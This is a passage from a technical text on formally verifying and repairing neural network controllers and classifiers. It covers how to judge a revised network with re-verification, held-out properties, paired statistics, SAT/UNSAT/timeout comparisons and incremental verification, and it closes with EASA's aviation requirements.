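Even when every cell passes, the guarantee doesn't cover every state in the verified area. A system that starts near the edge could leave the area on its next step, and nobody has checked how it behaves outside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of V just outside the area and certify only the states where V is below that. Since V keeps falling, a system that starts in one of these states can never leave the area. These states form a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all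 states from which the system returns to its target.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that unless the starting networks are good, the loop can't remove its counterexamples, which pile up until training fails. Their method first trains on states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and expands the training area as the controller improves. It starts adding counterexamples only after this stage. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training area, so uniform sampling would rarely have hit it.

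Li and colleagues obtained regions of attraction with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. The upper figure corresponds to a much smaller increase in width, because volume grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, a region seven times as wide in every direction has almost 118,000 times the volume. Li and colleagues also adapted the verifier α,β-CROWN to check these conditions, which made verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, the solver that earlier work used.

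Most recent methods use a fast gradient search for counterexamples during training and save the verifier for the end. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) does this because verifiers take too long to run repeatedly. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) runs the verifier Marabou repeatedly during training, and adds several samples from around each counterexample so that the networks learn to correct more than a single point.

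Ledesma Martin and Pauli, like Li and colleagues, leave a small area around the target unverified. V is close to 0 there and can fall only by tiny amounts, which numerical errors can hide. The proof therefore shows that the system gets close to its target, but not that it settles exactly on it. That is enough for most machines if the excluded area is smaller than the error the application can tolerate.

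## Judging whether the revised model is better

The quickest test of a revised network is to run it on the old counterexamples. If any of them still breaks the property, the revision has failed. Passing them all is only weak evidence of success, because each counterexample is one point in the failure region, and the revision may only have shrunk that region or moved it.

Both can happen to the maintenance network. The first round of repair lowered the ReLU weight w to 0.833, which corrected the counterexample (0.65, 0.65, 0.5) but left violations in 1.4 per cent of the box. Now suppose the team had retrained the network instead and obtained

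f = 0.3 − ReLU(v − t) − 0.1h

This network satisfies the property throughout the old failure region, and its score at the base input is still 0.25. But it recommends an inspection whenever vibration is well above temperature, which violates the property in 17 per cent of the box.

| | Original | w = 0.833 | w = 0.55 | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the old counterexample | −0.05 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.25 |
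| Lowest score in the box | −0.18 | −0.113 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Share of the box that fails | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0% | 17% |
| Lowest margin on a held-out property | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Decisions changed, over all readings | – | 3.6% | 13% | 44% |

On the first row alone, the retrained network looks like the best of the four. The other rows come from the checks below.

### Verifying the original property again

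The next check is to run the verifier on the original property over its whole input set. The property, the required margin, the verifier's version and the time limit should be the same as before, because a better verifier can make an unchanged network look improved. In one test from *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a faster version of Marabou determined the breaking point for 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, compared with 160 for the ordinary version on the same network.

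### Inputs and properties kept out of the revision

A network can satisfy a robustness property in every input box the team worked on and still violate it in others. The team should therefore set aside some base inputs before it starts collecting counterexamples, and run the verifier on them with both the old and the new network. Both must be tested on the same inputs, because if each is tested only on those it classifies correctly, the new network can score higher by misclassifying fragile inputs, which removes them from its test.

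Held-out properties show whether the revision damaged other requirements. For the maintenance network, one such property could be that an inspection must follow whenever vibration and temperature are both at least 0.8. The score f must then be negative, so the margin is −f. The original network satisfies this property with a margin of 0.30, the repaired network with w = 0.55 satisfies it with a margin of only 0.03, and the retrained network violates it. A report that gave only the verifier's answer would hide the drop from 0.30 to 0.03.

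If the team examines the counterexamples in a held-out set and trains on them, it needs a new held-out set to judge the next revision.

### Accuracy by class and changed outputs

Overall accuracy can rise while the network gets worse at its intended task. Suppose a test set has 950 healthy machines and 50 faulty ones. The original network raises 30 false alarms and misses 2 faulty machines. A revised version raises 5 false alarms and misses 12. Accuracy rises from 96.8 to 98.3 per cent, but the share of faulty machines that the network catches falls from 96 to 76 per cent.

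Even accuracy by class shows only the net effect. If accuracy on 10,000 test inputs rises by 0.2 percentage points, the revision may have corrected 20 inputs and broken none, or corrected 220 and broken 200. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, separates the two cases by looking only at the inputs that changed. With c corrected and b broken, it computes

z = (c − b) / √(c + b)

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. The first case gives 4.5 and the second about 1.0.

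Counting changed outputs doesn't require labels, so the team can do it on ordinary operating records. Counting every possible reading equally, the repaired maintenance network changed its decision for 13 per cent of them. The old failure region makes up 0.7 per cent. About 19 in 20 of the changed decisions therefore lie outside the box, where the repair wasn't meant to change anything. They include the missed inspection at (0.8, 0.6, 0.5). An expert should review a sample of these decisions before the network goes into use.

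### Patterns in the new counterexamples

If violations remain, the team should collect new counterexamples and repeat the analysis of features and change sets. The original maintenance network failed only when vibration and temperature rose together. The retrained one fails when vibration alone rises by 0.3 or temperature alone falls by 0.3, and the smallest breaking ε fell from 0.214 to 0.119. This is a new fault, so the old diagnosis does not apply.

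An unchanged failure pattern, like TaxiNet's remaining failure at the runway intersection, suggests that the revision did not address the cause.

### SAT, UNSAT and timeout before and after

A fall in the number of SAT answers is good news only if the queries have become UNSAT. Suppose a team runs the same 100 queries on the old and the new network, and gets these results:

| Old network | New: SAT | New: UNSAT | New: timeout | Total, old |
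|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 22 | 3 | 15 | 40 |
| UNSAT | 2 | 43 | 5 | 50 |
| Timeout | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total, new | 25 | 48 | 27 | 100 |

SAT answers have fallen from 40 to 25, but proofs have also fallen, from 50 to 48. Most of the apparent improvement comes from timeouts, which have risen from 10 to 27. Any query that timed out may be a failure, so the old network failed on between 40 and 50 queries, and the new one fails on between 25 and 52. The new network could therefore be worse.

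The individual cells matter more than the totals. The verifier proved only 3 of the 18 queries that stopped being SAT. The other 15 now time out and should be rerun with a longer time limit or a divided input range. An expert should look first at the 2 queries that went from UNSAT to SAT, because the revised model violates properties there that the original was proven to satisfy.

When Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used the DL2 penalty to train a network never to confuse clothing with footwear, the share of queries that were neither proved nor timed out fell by about 47 percentage points. Proofs rose by only 12 points, and timeouts rose by the other 35.

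### Reusing earlier verification work

These checks increase the number of verification queries. Incremental verification makes the queries faster by reusing results from earlier runs. Which results it can reuse depends on whether the network or the query has changed.

When the weights change, the old search tree is still a useful guide. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, present a method called Olive for networks that keep the same architecture and property but have slightly different weights. An earlier tool, Ivan, skips the splits that the old search had to make anyway and starts from the final pieces, the leaves of the tree. Olive does the same but visits the leaves in order of how likely they are to contain a counterexample. Its score for a leaf is

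σ × (depth / number of ReLUs) + (1 − σ) × (lower bound / worst lower bound in the tree)

where σ sets the balance between the terms. A deep leaf has few unresolved ReLUs, so a violation found there is less likely to be spurious. A very negative bound leaves more room for a real violation. One version of Olive always takes the most promising leaf, while the other sometimes tries less promising ones in case the old tree is misleading.

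In the maintenance network, the old counterexample was in the active case. After the edit to w = 0.833, Olive would check that case first and find the remaining violation at the corner without checking the inactive case.

The order can't save much work when the property holds, because the verifier then has to check every leaf. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,445 queries on 15 altered networks, made by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantisation). They chose ε so that each query had a large search tree, which left out the easy ones. The version that also tries less promising leaves was on average 1.7 to 36 times as fast as a search from scratch, depending on the network, with a median of 2.8. Nearly all of its advantage over Ivan came from queries with a counterexample. Ivan was slower but decided more of the queries that the search from scratch didn't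 finish, 105 compared with 85.

Reusing the old tree stops saving time when the network has changed too much. On two image classifiers, Olive was faster than a search from scratch when up to 3 per cent of the weights were pruned. At 7 per cent, it was about 8 times slower on one and 14 times slower on the other. But on two digit classifiers its speed-ups were largest at 12 per cent, so the share of changed weights does not reliably predict when the old tree will help.

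Zhang and colleagues mention repair as a use for the method but didn't test it. The method seems well suited to a repair that changes a few weights, but probably not to a network retrained from a new random start, even with the same architecture. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes that the benefit depends on the size of the change. Its method searches the branch that held the old counterexample first, then unfinished branches, and last those with an old proof.

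A verifier can reuse learned conflicts, the combinations of ReLU states it has found to be impossible, when the network stays the same and the new query has a smaller input set or a stricter description of the violation. Changing the weights can make these combinations possible again, so the verifier has to discard its conflicts after a repair. It can then learn new ones while it searches for each input's breaking point or divides a difficult box.

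For breaking points on MNIST, reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The other test used 680 queries from a loop that trained a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller on the certificate's own counterexamples. On the 491 queries that needed splitting, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up. The gain for the whole loop would be smaller because this average leaves out the 189 queries that needed no splitting.

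Some tools also share proofs between many queries about one input. They store a template, a set of ranges for the units in one layer that provably guarantees the property. If a new query's ranges at that layer lie inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2, if half the queries match, this saves at most 36 per cent of the work (0.5 × 5/7), and making and checking templates offsets part of that saving. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that templates sometimes slow verification down. Their tool first tries a small sample of queries and drops the templates if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. A template depends only on the layers after it, so in principle it would remain valid after a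 repair that changes only the layers before it.

### Does a repair carry over to unseen cases?

An UNSAT answer proves the property for every input in the set the verifier checked. The evidence that improvements generalise beyond that set is encouraging but limited. The car detector of Dreossi and colleagues also improved on counterexamples kept out of training, although the same picture generator had produced both the training and held-out sets. The QLL experiments provide stronger evidence, because a verifier proved the property for more of the test images.

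Direct repair of the weights is harder to judge. The MNIST repairs by Boetius and colleagues barely changed test accuracy, but test accuracy doesn't measure whether the network also became more robust around images that weren't used in the repair. One could check this by verifying the boxes around a few hundred held-out images before and after the repair and comparing the results in a table like the one above.

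Revision barely worsened performance on other inputs for most of the repaired ACAS Xu networks, but it made the drone controller's error much larger. The effect depends on both the property and the method, so each revised model needs its own measurements.

### What a report should contain

An outsider should be able to repeat the comparison. That requires:

- the exact property, with the input set, units and required margin
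- the files of both networks, in the number format used in deployment
- the verifier's version, settings, time limit and hardware
- the table of SAT, UNSAT and timeout for each query before and after
- the counterexamples themselves, with the replayed outputs and the experts' verdicts
- how and when the team chose the held-out inputs and properties
- accuracy by class and the number of corrected and broken outputs
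- the number of revisions the team tried, including those it rejected

People often omit the last item, but it affects how to interpret the others. If a team trains twenty networks and reports the one with the best held-out result, some of that result is luck. A final test on inputs that played no part in the choice would remove this bias.

### What EASA asks for

In European aviation, the outside body that assesses compliance is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Elboher and colleagues write that EASA expects neural network verification to become an accepted way to show compliance, but considers that current methods can handle only limited network sizes and kinds of property.

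*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, lists questions that an authority should put to an applicant. They include how the applicant verified the model's robustness and generalisation, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. EASA also expects control over changes to the system, monitoring after deployment, and an amount of evidence in proportion to the risk.

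The paper gives no procedure for handling a property that fails, but its emphasis on a declared operational domain suggests some responses. An applicant could correct the network and repeat the verification, narrow the domain to exclude the failing inputs, or show that another part of the system catches the error. In each case, the safety assessment would have to include the counterexample and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Airbus took the first approach with the runway classifier that Elboher and colleagues studied. It will not use that network in its products and is developing more robust ones, based partly on the analysis.

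According to EASA's paper, an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This rule could also cover a language model that repairs a network by editing its weights, if a verifier then checks the edited network, but a few spot checks would hardly count as full verification.

The detailed requirements are still changing. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A proposed Issue 3 (EASA, 2026), released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning. A separate EASA notice from November 2025 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions between authorities and applicants. These would be a good time to agree on what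 should follow from a SAT answer or a timeout, before either occurs.
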